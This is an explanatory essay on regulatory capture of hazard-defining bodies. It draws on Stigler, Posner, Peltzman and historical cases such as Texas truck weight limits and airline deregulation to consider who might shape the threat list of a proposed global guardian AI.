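# Regulatory capture of bodies that define hazards, and what it implies for a global AI enforcer

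## What regulatory capture is, and why the power to define danger attracts it

Regulatory capture is the process by which a rule-making body comes to serve those it exists to restrain. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in American agencies that set prices, license firms or police safety. Commentators also cite capture to explain large failures of oversight, such as those linked to the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of the bodies they accuse are hazard-defining bodies, meaning committees, agencies or firms whose lists, thresholds or classifications decide what others must treat as dangerous. Inspection and punishment depend on these definitions. If an enforcer reliably stops whatever is on its list, whoever controls the list decides what gets stopped, which gives interested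 parties a reason to capture the body that writes it.

That question bears on a proposal from AI research for a guardian AI, which would have worldwide power to detect and stop listed dangers and little authority beyond that. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched an early, broader version with access to surveillance systems across the world and a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals. Nobody has built such a system, so any account of who would shape its list of dangers must be inferred from existing institutions.

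### Defining, exempting, enforcing

On a road past a school, for example, the town council defines the hazard when it decides that driving above 20 miles an hour is dangerous. The law creates an exemption by letting ambulances go faster on an emergency call. A police officer enforces the limit by stopping drivers who break it.

A haulage firm that wants its lorries through at 40 can apply pressure at any of these points. It can pay the officer to look away, but that is a crime, it has to be repeated with every new officer, and anyone on the pavement can see the lorries speeding. It can ask for an exemption for "essential deliveries". Or it can persuade the council that 40 is safe, after which even an honest officer would have no reason to stop the lorries.

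If a camera that never misses and takes no bribes replaces the officer, the firm can no longer buy its way past enforcement, so it puts all the money it spent there into influencing the definition and the exemption. A rival also gains a motive to influence the definition. If it can persuade the council to class lorries over five years old as a hazard, the camera will clear its competitors off the road at no charge. Better enforcement therefore makes writing the rule more valuable. The same reasoning gives reason to expect pressure on a guardian AI's threat definition, which sets the acts, objects or capabilities it must stop, and on the list of parties it must leave alone.

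Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, recount the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that the prize of regulatory capture is the state's power to coerce, which even the most powerful private citizen lacks. They also point to grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms from new requirements and so raise newcomers' relative costs. Such an exemption can be worth as much to a firm as a favourable definition of a hazard.

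### What has to be true before something counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition covers both the text of a rule and the way officials apply it. It is stricter than everyday usage, in which people often call any rule that a big company likes "capture".

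The hardest part is the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss do not define. Some people would infer it from the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others would calculate it with welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss ask only that anyone alleging capture commit to an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggested one workable benchmark, the purposes of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld.

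Even with a benchmark, it can be hard to judge whether a regulator was captured. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives two reasons for this in the case of financial deregulation. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, because policies only change the odds, and many of the decisions that critics attacked were within the range of plausible disagreement at the time. Both problems are probably worse for rare catastrophes. Neither twenty years without an accident nor a single accident shows whether a committee was right to leave a danger off its list.

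The definition of capture also requires repetition, since an agency that decides hundreds of cases will sometimes side with the industry on the merits. This requirement is hard to apply to a threat definition, which somebody might write once and a machine might then apply millions of times. Each application could reasonably count as a repetition, but Carpenter and Moss had agencies in mind and do not address the point.

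Carpenter and Moss also want evidence that firms knowingly pushed the policy away from the public interest. An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator. It may have been lucky, the officials may have made a mistake, or the benefit may be a by-product of a rule that serves everybody. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common.

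They use "industry" as shorthand. A trade union or an activist group could also capture a regulator. The obvious candidates to capture a guardian AI are the firms or states that make it or the technology it polices.

Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where firms have fought the agency and won. If the legislature meant to serve those firms from the start, he sees no capture. The difference matters for a guardian AI because its builders might write the threat definition themselves before the system ran. Posner would not call that capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition suits the problem better. It could include this case because it allows for an industry that obtains favourable rules at the moment of enactment.

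### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public is worse off than with no regulation, so abolishing the regulation, or entirely replacing the policy and the agency, would be an improvement.

Moss and Carpenter express this in simple algebra in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same volume. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes, either by shrinking the benefits or by adding to the costs. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some cut-off *η*, which may be zero. Capture is strong once *B* − *K* − *C* drops below *η*. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, with a cut-off of zero. Capture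 is then strong if it causes a loss of more than 40. A loss of 15 would still leave a net gain of 25, so the capture would be weak, while a loss of 50 would turn the gain into a net loss of 10.

The calculation measures harm to the public, not how much influence the industry had. Firms could dictate an entire safety code and still leave people safer than they would be with no code. But if a rule was barely worth having, even a small distortion can make it not worth having at all.

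Moss and Carpenter think that most regulation, perhaps all of it, suffers from weak capture, and they suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mainly from American agencies, and they partly credit judicial review, a press that informs voters, and procedures that require officials to publish draft rules and take comments. Their optimism applies to a guardian AI only to the extent that whoever writes its list is subject to comparable checks. The remedy for strong capture may not carry over either. After Deepwater Horizon, the US Department of the Interior was able to break up its offshore drilling regulator and start again, but a system designed to resist changes to its goals might not allow that.

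Capture can make regulation too strict or too weak. Early writers worried about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. In recent decades the more common complaint has been corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. When a regulator keeps a list of dangers, entry-barrier capture adds things that mainly threaten somebody's market share, while corrosive capture leaves off things that belong there. A single firm could want both, so that its rivals' products are listed and its own are not.

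### How influence works, and whom it serves

Much confusion about capture comes from seeing a mechanism and assuming an outcome, or the reverse. A mechanism is a means of influence, such as a campaign donation, a job offer, or test results that only the company holds. The outcome is whose interest the resulting rule serves.

Lobbying alone does not establish capture, because firms often lobby and lose. A subtler error is to infer capture from a decision that benefits an industry. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which suited the stations already on the air, and later writers commonly attributed the decision to those stations' quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination by Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of that influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers,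 had supported the decision.

There are three broad kinds of explanation for how industries get their way. The first is material interest, where the industry can reward or punish officials and politicians through money, careers, votes or budgets. The second is control of information, where the industry holds facts that the regulator needs, or sends it more material than its staff can check. The third is a shared outlook, where officials sincerely come to see the problem as the industry does.

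Carpenter and Moss's definition fits all of these, so long as the industry set out to get the result, but they call for different safeguards. A ban on taking jobs in the industry may restrain an official who wants one, but it does little about an official who doesn't and simply agrees with the company.

### Agencies that age: Huntington and Bernstein

People worried about capture before there was a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older, until it became "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that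 one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened early. Posner notes that Woodrow Wilson remarked on the phenomenon in 1911, and *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (Novak, 2014) dates the capture thesis itself to soon after the Second World War.

The best-known early case study, Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), is also about the ICC. "Marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away. Farmers and commercial shippers, angry at high and discriminatory railroad rates, drove the commission's creation in 1887 and supported it against the railroads and the courts for three decades. Their support weakened after the First World War because the worst abuses had ended, the farm vote was shrinking, and the railroads had accepted regulation. Huntington argued that an agency needs allies to protect its budget and powers,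 and that the ICC turned to the railroads for them.

The railroads' requests then largely concerned definitions and exemptions. They pressed for the ICC's authority to cover their competitors. The commission acknowledged in 1932 that shippers had almost no interest in having it regulate trucking charges. The demand came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum charges to stop truckers from undercutting trains. Congress brought trucking under the ICC in 1935 and inland shipping in 1940, over the opposition of farm organisations and, at first, of most truckers. The railroads later urged an end to the exemptions for trucks carrying farm produce and for vessels carrying bulk cargo. Meanwhile, they won their own exemption through a 1948 act that let the ICC protect carriers' joint rate-setting bodies from antitrust law.

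Huntington's evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Railroad representatives helped draft the trucking legislation, which is strong evidence of intent and action. He also had a benchmark for the public interest, since Congress had written "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation" into the law in 1940. His evidence of harm is less clear. The coastal shipping fleet fell from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 ten years later, but Huntington attributed the decline to the war and railroad competition as well as to an unsympathetic commission.

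Three years after Huntington, the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalised the story into a life cycle for regulatory commissions, consisting of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Posner objects that the metaphor is misleading because people grow old without anybody attacking them, whereas Bernstein described outside firms taking over an agency.

In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein noted that when an agency's main purpose is to protect health and safety, its idea of the public interest tends to converge with the regulated firm's business interest, because no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor. He added that when a technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating it and promoting it can disappear. Some of this convergence is real, but a company and its regulator can agree that reactors should be safe and still put the threshold for "unsafe"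 somewhere the public would not. Their agreement on the goal makes the company's influence on the threshold harder to spot.

*Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) listed serious gaps in the ageing story. The story does not explain why only the regulated firms, and not their customers, should be able to capture an agency, or why an industry strong enough to take over its regulator did not prevent the regulator's creation. The ICC may have favoured the railroads from the start, since they had supported the 1887 act as a way to shore up their cartels. And a theory that agencies drift towards "the industry" cannot predict which industry an agency will favour when it regulates several that compete.

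Posner's broadest complaint was that the political scientists had offered a hypothesis without a theory to support it. That is a little unfair to Huntington, who argued that agencies need political support and take it where they can find it. But he did not explain why some groups can supply that support and others cannot, a question Stigler's economic theory addressed.

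## Truck weight limits and job licences: Stigler's economic theory

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is designed and operated mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product that only some groups have the means to acquire. Most economists at the time saw it as a remedy for market failures such as monopoly. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace the article to his earlier work with Claire Friedland, in which the two found no evidence that regulating electric utilities had lowered prices for consumers. Stigler wanted to know why regulation existed and lasted if it failed at its stated purpose.

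### What an industry can get from the state

Because the state can coerce, it can grant an industry four kinds of favour. The most obvious is money. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, even if they carried no mail. An industry can also ask the state to keep out new competitors, to fix prices, or to suppress substitutes for its product and encourage complements, the goods people buy alongside it. In Stigler's example, butter producers want less margarine and more bread. He also mentions building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

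An industry may prefer a barrier to entry to a cash subsidy because it would have to share the cash with newcomers. If ten firms split a subsidy of 100, each gets 10, but if the money attracts ten more firms, each gets 5. A barrier to entry prevents this. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Cash is better for an industry only where supply cannot easily expand.

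Stigler therefore proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,003 in 1967, although trucking freight grew greatly and would-be carriers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

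These favours come with drawbacks for the industry. Small firms have political influence too, so the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Official procedures cause costly delays, and outsiders get a say, such as when a town fights to keep an unprofitable railway line.

A guardian AI with a narrow mandate could not hand out cash or set prices, but it could still block newcomers and substitutes. If Stigler was right that firms would often rather have such barriers than money, they would still have good reason to capture the definition of a threat, even under a narrow mandate.

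### Why small groups beat large ones

Stigler held that when the state grants an industry this kind of power, everyone else loses more than the industry gains. He thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas if they had been informed and had voted on them directly. But they had no direct vote and little reason to inform themselves.

$5 billion a year, spread over roughly 200 million Americans, is about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study oil policy and change their vote over $25. If a hundred refiners had shared $2.5 billion equally, each would have had $25 million a year at stake, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying.

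A group that knows what to ask for must still act together to get it, as the economist Sam Peltzman explains in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. Each member is tempted to let the others pay, since all of them benefit whether or not they contribute. A small group of producers can overcome this more easily than millions of consumers can. Stigler was more tentative. He said that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and offered only as a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries could invest more in campaigns for legislation.

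Elections also give little weight to how much somebody cares. In a market, a large shipper "votes" many times a day by buying transport, while a person who never travels doesn't vote. In politics everybody decides at once, on many issues, through representatives. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined opponents of all ten. The people who benefit from the refusals each gain only a little and mostly don't notice, so the politician can't count on their support to stay in office.

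In Stigler's account, political parties sell regulation in exchange for votes and resources. An industry can donate money, raise funds, employ party workers, and pay for campaigns to persuade its own members and other affected industries. Stigler conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because any company can legitimately send work to a politician's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a physician. Large industries pay more because they want costlier programmes and provoke more opposition. The smallest industries cannot afford to take part unless they have an advantage such as being concentrated in a sparsely populated district.

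### Truck weight limits

Stigler then looked at limits on the size and weight of trucks, which had an obvious safety purpose. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks can damage roads, but they were also taking freight from the railroads. Trucks had worked almost entirely within cities before 1925, and by 1930 they carried an estimated 4 per cent of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles. They competed best with the railroads over short distances.

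He expected each state's weight limit to reflect three interests. Farmers who owned trucks would want to run heavy ones. Railroads would fight hardest where their hauls were short, because trucks threatened them most there. The public would worry about road damage, but less so where the roads were good. He used a regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. The table shows his coefficients converted into pounds. The t-value is the size of an estimate relative to its uncertainty, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat a result as more than chance.

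| Difference between states | Change in limit for four-wheel trucks | Change in limit for six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +3,360 lb (t = 3.99) | +4,370 lb (t = 2.01) |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | +2,870 lb (t = 2.77) | +7,880 lb (t = 2.97) |
| 10 percentage points more highway with a high-quality surface | +2,640 lb (t above 3) | +2,530 lb (t = 1.15) |

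All the estimates are in the direction Stigler predicted. He wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but road quality is not significant for six-wheel trucks. Together the variables explain about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rail result is consistent with railroads having shaped the rules, while the road result, where it holds, is consistent with the ordinary explanation that legislators were protecting roads.

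Stigler's most striking evidence came from Texas and Louisiana, where he called the railroads' participation "incontrovertible". A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The same load does the same damage to a road in either case. These two states also had the country's lowest total weight limits for four-wheel trucks, at about 13,500 pounds. The next lowest limit was 18,000, and New York allowed 33,600.

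Stigler inferred the railroads' role from the rule itself, and cited no letter, meeting or draft bill. The Texas rule was also more complicated than he suggested. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described its exemption in *Sproles v. Binford*, a 1931 ruling on a trucking company's challenge. The exemption allowed loads of up to 14,000 pounds on trips to or from the nearest practicable loading point of a "common carrier", meaning a firm that transports goods for the general public. The court noted that common carriers included trucking firms such as the one that was suing. But a trucking firm that picked up the goods there would still have faced the 7,000-pound limit on the long haul, and a railroad would not.

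There was also a public-interest case for the exemption. The district court expected the exempt trips to average four to eight miles and so make little use of the highways. Truckers replied that a cargo limit made no sense because road damage depends on a vehicle's total weight and how its wheels spread it. The same act separately limited the weight per inch of tyre width. In *Sproles v. Binford* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cargo limit, which affected at most 5,500 of the state's 206,000 trucks. The Court left such debatable questions to the legislature and accepted that Texas could try to distribute traffic fairly between highways and railroads. On that view, the railroads' gain could have been a by-product of a legitimate policy.

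### The cotton law

A separate Texas law of 1931 left better evidence of intent. It barred trucks from carrying more than ten bales of cotton unless a plant called a compress had first squeezed the bales to make them denser. In the preamble, the legislature blamed cotton trucks for an "appalling loss of life", ruined highways and fire hazards. In *J. H. McLeaish & Co. v. Binford* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas heard from people who bought cotton inland and trucked it to Houston. Compression only added to their costs, and in practice the law would have sent their cotton by rail.

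The lawyer for the inland compresses testified that his firm had drafted a tentative bill and that he had supported the version that passed before legislative committees. He admitted telling a committee that the compresses would benefit. A railroad's freight manager testified that the amount of cotton moving by truck had nearly tripled in two years.

The judges found that the evidence fairly supported the preamble's claims that cotton trucks caused congestion, spills and fires. But the law did little about these dangers and instead drove one kind of cotton off the roads, so the court temporarily blocked its enforcement. The judges also hinted that rival cotton interests at the ports might be behind the lawsuit. This case is more awkward for a body that defines hazards than an invented danger would be, because the hazard was real and an interested party had helped write the definition so that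 the remedy brought it business.

### Who needed a licence first

Licensing controls entry to an occupation directly, because practising without a licence is a crime. Stigler recorded the year each state first regulated entry to each of 11 occupations, from beauticians to veterinarians. He expected states to regulate an occupation earlier if it made up a larger share of the workforce, because it would have more votes, and if more of its members lived in big cities, because they could organise more easily.

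The results were weak, and Stigler said so. Of the 22 coefficients he estimated, 13 were not statistically significant, and two of the nine he counted as significant have t-values below 2. When he pooled the occupations, the coefficient for urbanization was −12.133 (t = 4.00), which means that states licensed an occupation about 1.2 years earlier for every extra ten percentage points of its members in big cities. The coefficient for occupation size was −0.450 (t = 0.59), too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Stigler's theory, votes are one of the two things parties want in return for regulation, but these data don't clearly show that states licensed occupations with more voters earlier.

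Crude data may be part of the reason. For instance, Stigler used the number and location of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. He found some support for his theory in other comparisons. Veterinarians were the only group in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, who could organise against a licence. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

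Stigler also compared whole professions as they stood in 1960. The ten licensed professions had an average income of $8,741, compared with $5,768 for seven unlicensed ones. But restricting entry can itself raise incomes, and Stigler merely assumed that the licensed professions had been better paid before licensing. Neither size nor urbanization had any relation to licensing here, which does not fit well with the pooled result.

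### What the critics said

Carrigan and Coglianese object that Stigler examined only two kinds of regulation and that the support he found in one of them was mixed at best. They also think he failed to rule out the explanation he was attacking, that regulation serves the public interest. States with long rail hauls may have been sparsely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, and a legislature that cared only about safety might also have set a higher limit. Similarly, customers in big cities may have had more need of licences to tell competent dentists from bad ones. Stigler also assumed, rather than showed, that private and public interests conflicted.

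They also criticise Stigler for not distinguishing legislators from agency officials. Legislatures passed the truck limits and the licensing laws, but he extends his conclusions to appointed commissions such as the ICC. Commissioners don't stand for election, so an industry can't offer them the campaign help it offers legislators. Many bodies that define hazards also consist of appointees, so the theory has to explain how an industry would influence them, perhaps through the politicians who appoint them and set their budgets. Carrigan and Coglianese add that some officials may care more about their agency's mission than about their own gain.

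The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in ProMarket, flatly denied Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". He argued that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a regulation will do good. Peltzman accepted that the claim can't explain how regulation begins, because industries have opposed too many new regulations. He and Gary Becker later reworked the theory to include competition between several groups. Stigler also qualified the claim in his own article, writing that his argument did not mean every large industry could get what it wanted.

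The later history of the Texas limit fits his theory fairly well, because an organised group with a lot to lose changed how much politicians stood to gain from the limit. Fruit and vegetable growers in the Rio Grande Valley had to move their crops quickly, and many truckers carried illegal loads. Time magazine reported that inspectors blockaded the only highway out of the valley, eventually with armed police, and jailed drivers. The growers and shippers then formed a league that collected money from members and truckers, paid for bail and lawyers, and campaigned for a new law. Court challenges failed, but the legislature raised the limit to as much as 24,000 pounds.

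Stigler drew the same lesson for commissions. Economists had denounced the ICC for favouring railroads so often that the complaint had become a cliché, and he thought it made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners, or to the people who appointed them, would not produce a different commission. That would require changing the commission's political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads.

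## Airline and trucking deregulation: how the economic theory was revised

In 1978 Congress began to dismantle federal control of airline routes and fares, and in 1980 it opened trucking to new firms and loosened control of freight rates. Stigler had used both industries as examples of producers who acquired regulation to keep out rivals, so his theory implied that they should have been able to keep it. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk ask how a diffuse public interest beat the powerful companies and unions that wanted to preserve the old rules, and why the regulatory commissions, which people had expected to be a major obstacle, took the initiative.

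Congress had also passed several safety and environmental laws around 1970 that the affected industries resisted. A theory that industries acquire their own regulation has to explain both these laws and deregulation.

### Posner's objections

Posner thought Stigler's theory more promising than its rivals, but in 1974 he pointed out that regulators often favoured customers over the firms they regulated. The Brookings Institution's *Summary of the Papers* (1989) gives the example of railroads that had to keep running passenger trains on routes they wanted to abandon. Posner explained this by suggesting that an industry may share its gains with some of its customers. Regulation protects a company from competition, and the company uses part of the resulting profit to provide a cheap or loss-making service to a group with political influence. Other customers, who are not organised, pay for both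 the profit and the service.

Posner also attacked Stigler's claim that oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash grants because they would have had to share the cash with newcomers. He replied that the government could have limited the grants to firms that already existed on a certain date. If quotas wasted more money than grants would, everyone had a reason to switch, and the theory did not explain why they hadn't. He added that the Arab oil embargo had made it harder to dismiss the official reason for the quotas, which was to reduce dependence on foreign oil.

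Posner's most damaging complaint was that the theory was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". If a handful of firms obtain a favour, an economist can say that small groups organise easily. If thousands of farmers obtain one, the economist can say that they have many votes and can each contribute little, since 10,000 members giving $1 raise as much as ten giving $1,000. Posner had once thought the theory firmly predicted that industries with few companies and many employees would get their way, because the companies could organise and the employees could vote. Car makers fitted that description but failed to ward off safety and emission controls. This did not refute the theory either, because so few companies could collude privately and so had less need of the government's help.

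Posner also criticised economists for studying industries that looked captured and neglecting those that sought favours and failed to get them. Nobody had drawn a random sample of recent economic laws and checked how many the theory could explain. People who study hazard-defining bodies face the same problem, because a committee usually attracts attention only after something has gone badly wrong.

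### A price between competition and monopoly

In 1976 Peltzman published a model that allowed for customers' influence. His regulator wants political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), which falls when customers pay a higher price, *p*, and grows when the industry earns a higher profit, *π*. Profit is zero at the competitive price, which just covers costs, and greatest at the price a monopolist would choose.

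At the monopoly price, profit has reached its peak, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing while customers gain a good deal. A regulator who needs any support at all from customers will make that cut. Further cuts cost the industry more and more. The regulator stops where the support gained from customers by cutting the price a little further would just equal the support lost from the industry:

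−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*)

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units and each unit costs 20 to make, so that profit is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*). Economists measure what customers gain from a market by consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it is (100 − *p*)²/2, which comes to 3,200 at the competitive price of 20. Let the regulator's support equal profit minus *λ* (lambda) times the consumer surplus lost through a higher price:

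*M* = (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) − *λ*[3,200 − (100 − *p*)²/2]

The number *λ* is the political weight of a dollar lost by consumers, relative to a dollar of profit. Support is greatest where its rate of change is zero, at 120 − 2*p* − *λ*(100 − *p*) = 0, so:

*p* = (120 − 100*λ*)/(2 − *λ*)

| Weight on consumers' losses (*λ*) | Price | Industry's profit | Consumers' loss | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
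| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,778 | 356 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The waste in the last column is the part of the consumers' loss that nobody receives as profit. It comes from purchases that consumers would have made at a price of 20 but no longer make.

Stigler's strongest claim corresponds roughly to the first row, where the regulator gives consumers' losses no weight. In the middle row, the regulator gives a dollar of consumers' losses half the weight of a dollar of profit. This cuts their loss by about a quarter, but the industry still keeps 89 per cent of the monopoly profit. A price well below the monopoly level is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is independent, because an industry can make a visible concession and still get most of what it wanted.

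The balance can also shift when conditions change. In the 1970s the oil-exporting countries pushed up the world price of oil, which would have made American producers much richer. Washington's import quotas had favoured producers, but it now responded with price controls and later a special tax on the gains. The Brookings Institution reports that Peltzman saw the controls as a regulator restoring the political balance by giving consumers part of the windfall, rather than as a defeat for producers.

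### Why waste limits what a group can get

Gary Becker's 1983 model focused on the groups that press for and against regulation. One group seeks a benefit that another would have to pay for. The outcome depends on how effectively each produces political pressure compared with the other, so a badly organised group can win if its opponents are worse organised.

Waste gives consumers an advantage in opposing price increases. In the example above, raising the price from 20 to 21 brings the industry 79 and costs consumers 79.5, so their stakes are almost equal. Raising it from 59 to 60 brings the industry only 1 and costs consumers 40.5, so consumers have about forty times as much at stake. At some point their resistance should stop further increases, even if they organise badly.

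The same reasoning allows for regulation that serves the public. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to its neighbours and a filter would cost the factory $30. The neighbours have more to gain from the filter than the factory has to lose, so Becker's model gives a self-interested politician a reason to correct some market failures, which Stigler's model had not clearly done. But the factory's owner may still win if the damage is spread across a million people who barely notice it, while the owner alone pays for the filter.

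### Wilson's four patterns

Whether people organise depends partly on how thinly a regulation spreads its costs and benefits. In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four patterns on this basis.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | Entry controls that protect existing airlines |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with employers and unions on opposite sides |
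| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety and pollution laws |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security pensions |

Stigler's theory works best for client politics. In entrepreneurial politics, the people who would benefit are too scattered to organise, so somebody else has to take up their cause and give politicians a reason to act. The campaigner Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

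Deregulation fell into the same category, since it threatened a limited number of carriers and unionised workers and promised gains to millions of passengers and shippers. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, writes in her essay for Lancieri and colleagues that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation and then on trucking. The reformers had an unusually good comparison because the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled flights between states but not within them, and the flights it controlled cost passengers much more per mile.

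*What caused airline deregulation*, by McDonnell, gives a similar account in its summary of Derthick and Quirk's history. Industry had captured the agencies, but politicians used hearings to hold them to account for blatant protectionism. Reformers drew on economists' research and on sympathetic appointees, such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who was made head of the CAB.

### How well the revised theory fitted

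Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, asked whether interest groups could explain deregulation without relying much on the public interest. He argued that regulation would end when it no longer produced enough gains to share. Under the rival account, governments deregulate when new technology or market conditions remove the market failure that justified regulation. The table gives his verdicts on six industries, as the Brookings Institution summarised them.

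| Industry | What happened before deregulation | Did the economic theory fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Competition from trucks eroded the gains, and a run of bankruptcies followed in the early 1970s | Yes |
| Airlines | Gains of about 10 per cent of revenue shrank after the late 1960s | Yes |
| Stockbroking | Brokers spent their fixed commissions on extra services, and big investors traded away from the New York exchange | Yes |
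| Banking | Limits on interest rates drove depositors to unregulated institutions | Yes |
| Trucking | Unionised workers' extra pay exceeded 30 per cent and was growing | No |
| Long-distance telephones | Microwave links made competition practical | Doubtful; the market-failure account fitted better |

The airlines are the most instructive success. The CAB stopped them from competing on price, so they competed by adding flights. The share of seats they filled fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s, which raised the cost of carrying each passenger. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the price stays at 46.7 while this kind of rivalry raises the unit cost from 20 to 46.7. The industry's profit disappears but customers still pay the higher price, so apart from any convenience the extra flights bring, the regulator annoys customers without helping the companies.

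The economic theory clearly fails to explain trucking deregulation. The companies were doing less well than before, but regulation ended while their unionised workers were still gaining a great deal from it. The market-failure account does not fit either, because there had never been much evidence of a market failure in trucking, and no change in technology explained why regulation ended when it did.

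At the meeting where Peltzman presented the review, the economist Roger Noll and the lawyer Michael Levine also disputed some of the cases he had counted as successes for the theory. They said that railroads had been losing money for years before deregulation, and that the payoffs from regulating airlines and telephones had been rising. If they were right about airlines, the theory failed to explain the two best-known cases of deregulation, airlines and trucking. Peltzman's test also had some of the vagueness that Posner had complained of. The theory set no threshold in advance for how far an industry's gains had to shrink before Congress would act, so Peltzman had to judge afterwards whether they had shrunk enough.

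Peltzman showed in his later essay for Lancieri and colleagues that timing mattered a great deal. In 1971 he served on a White House committee that was working on a plan to free trucking and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned everyone involved and told them to drop it, because most members had truckers and a branch of the Teamsters, the truckers' union, in their districts. The plan died, but as president a few years later, Ford told a new economic adviser to make transport deregulation the highest priority and said he wanted a bill within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted every item on the 1971 agenda.

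Peltzman attributes deregulation to inflation, which had made it politically valuable to point to an industry where prices were falling, and to the billions of dollars Congress was paying to cover a nationalised railroad's losses. He also saw the episode as an illustration of why industries so often oppose new regulation. Companies learn to deal with the institutions they have, so they tend to resist the creation of an agency and later its removal. Once a new agency exists, they start shaping what it does.

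### When officials can serve the public

Levine had worked at the CAB during deregulation and seen officials give up power over an industry. In *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda* (1990), he and Jennifer Forrence tried to explain how the same kind of official could serve an industry at one time and the public at another. They started from the fact that voters cannot watch officials closely, which gives officials some freedom of action, or "slack". Officials can use it to help an industry in return for political support or a later job, or to do what they think is right.

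On this account, capture requires an official to adopt a policy for private reasons, and the policy must be one that the public would reject if people were well informed and could organise without difficulty. Slack shrinks when an issue reaches the public agenda, because journalists, rival politicians and voters start to pay attention. Favours that an agency could have granted quietly then become harder to grant. The airline hearings fit this account well, because they made technical decisions about routes and fares something that ordinary passengers could be angry about.

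Richard Epstein, a law professor, made a similar distinction in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. Popular pressure can overwhelm an industry on notorious issues, but once the public has moved on, companies can obtain small changes to a statute that are worth a lot to them. In the same collection, Coglianese observed that the United States passed many environmental laws in the 1970s and very few afterwards, though he did not attribute this to visibility alone.

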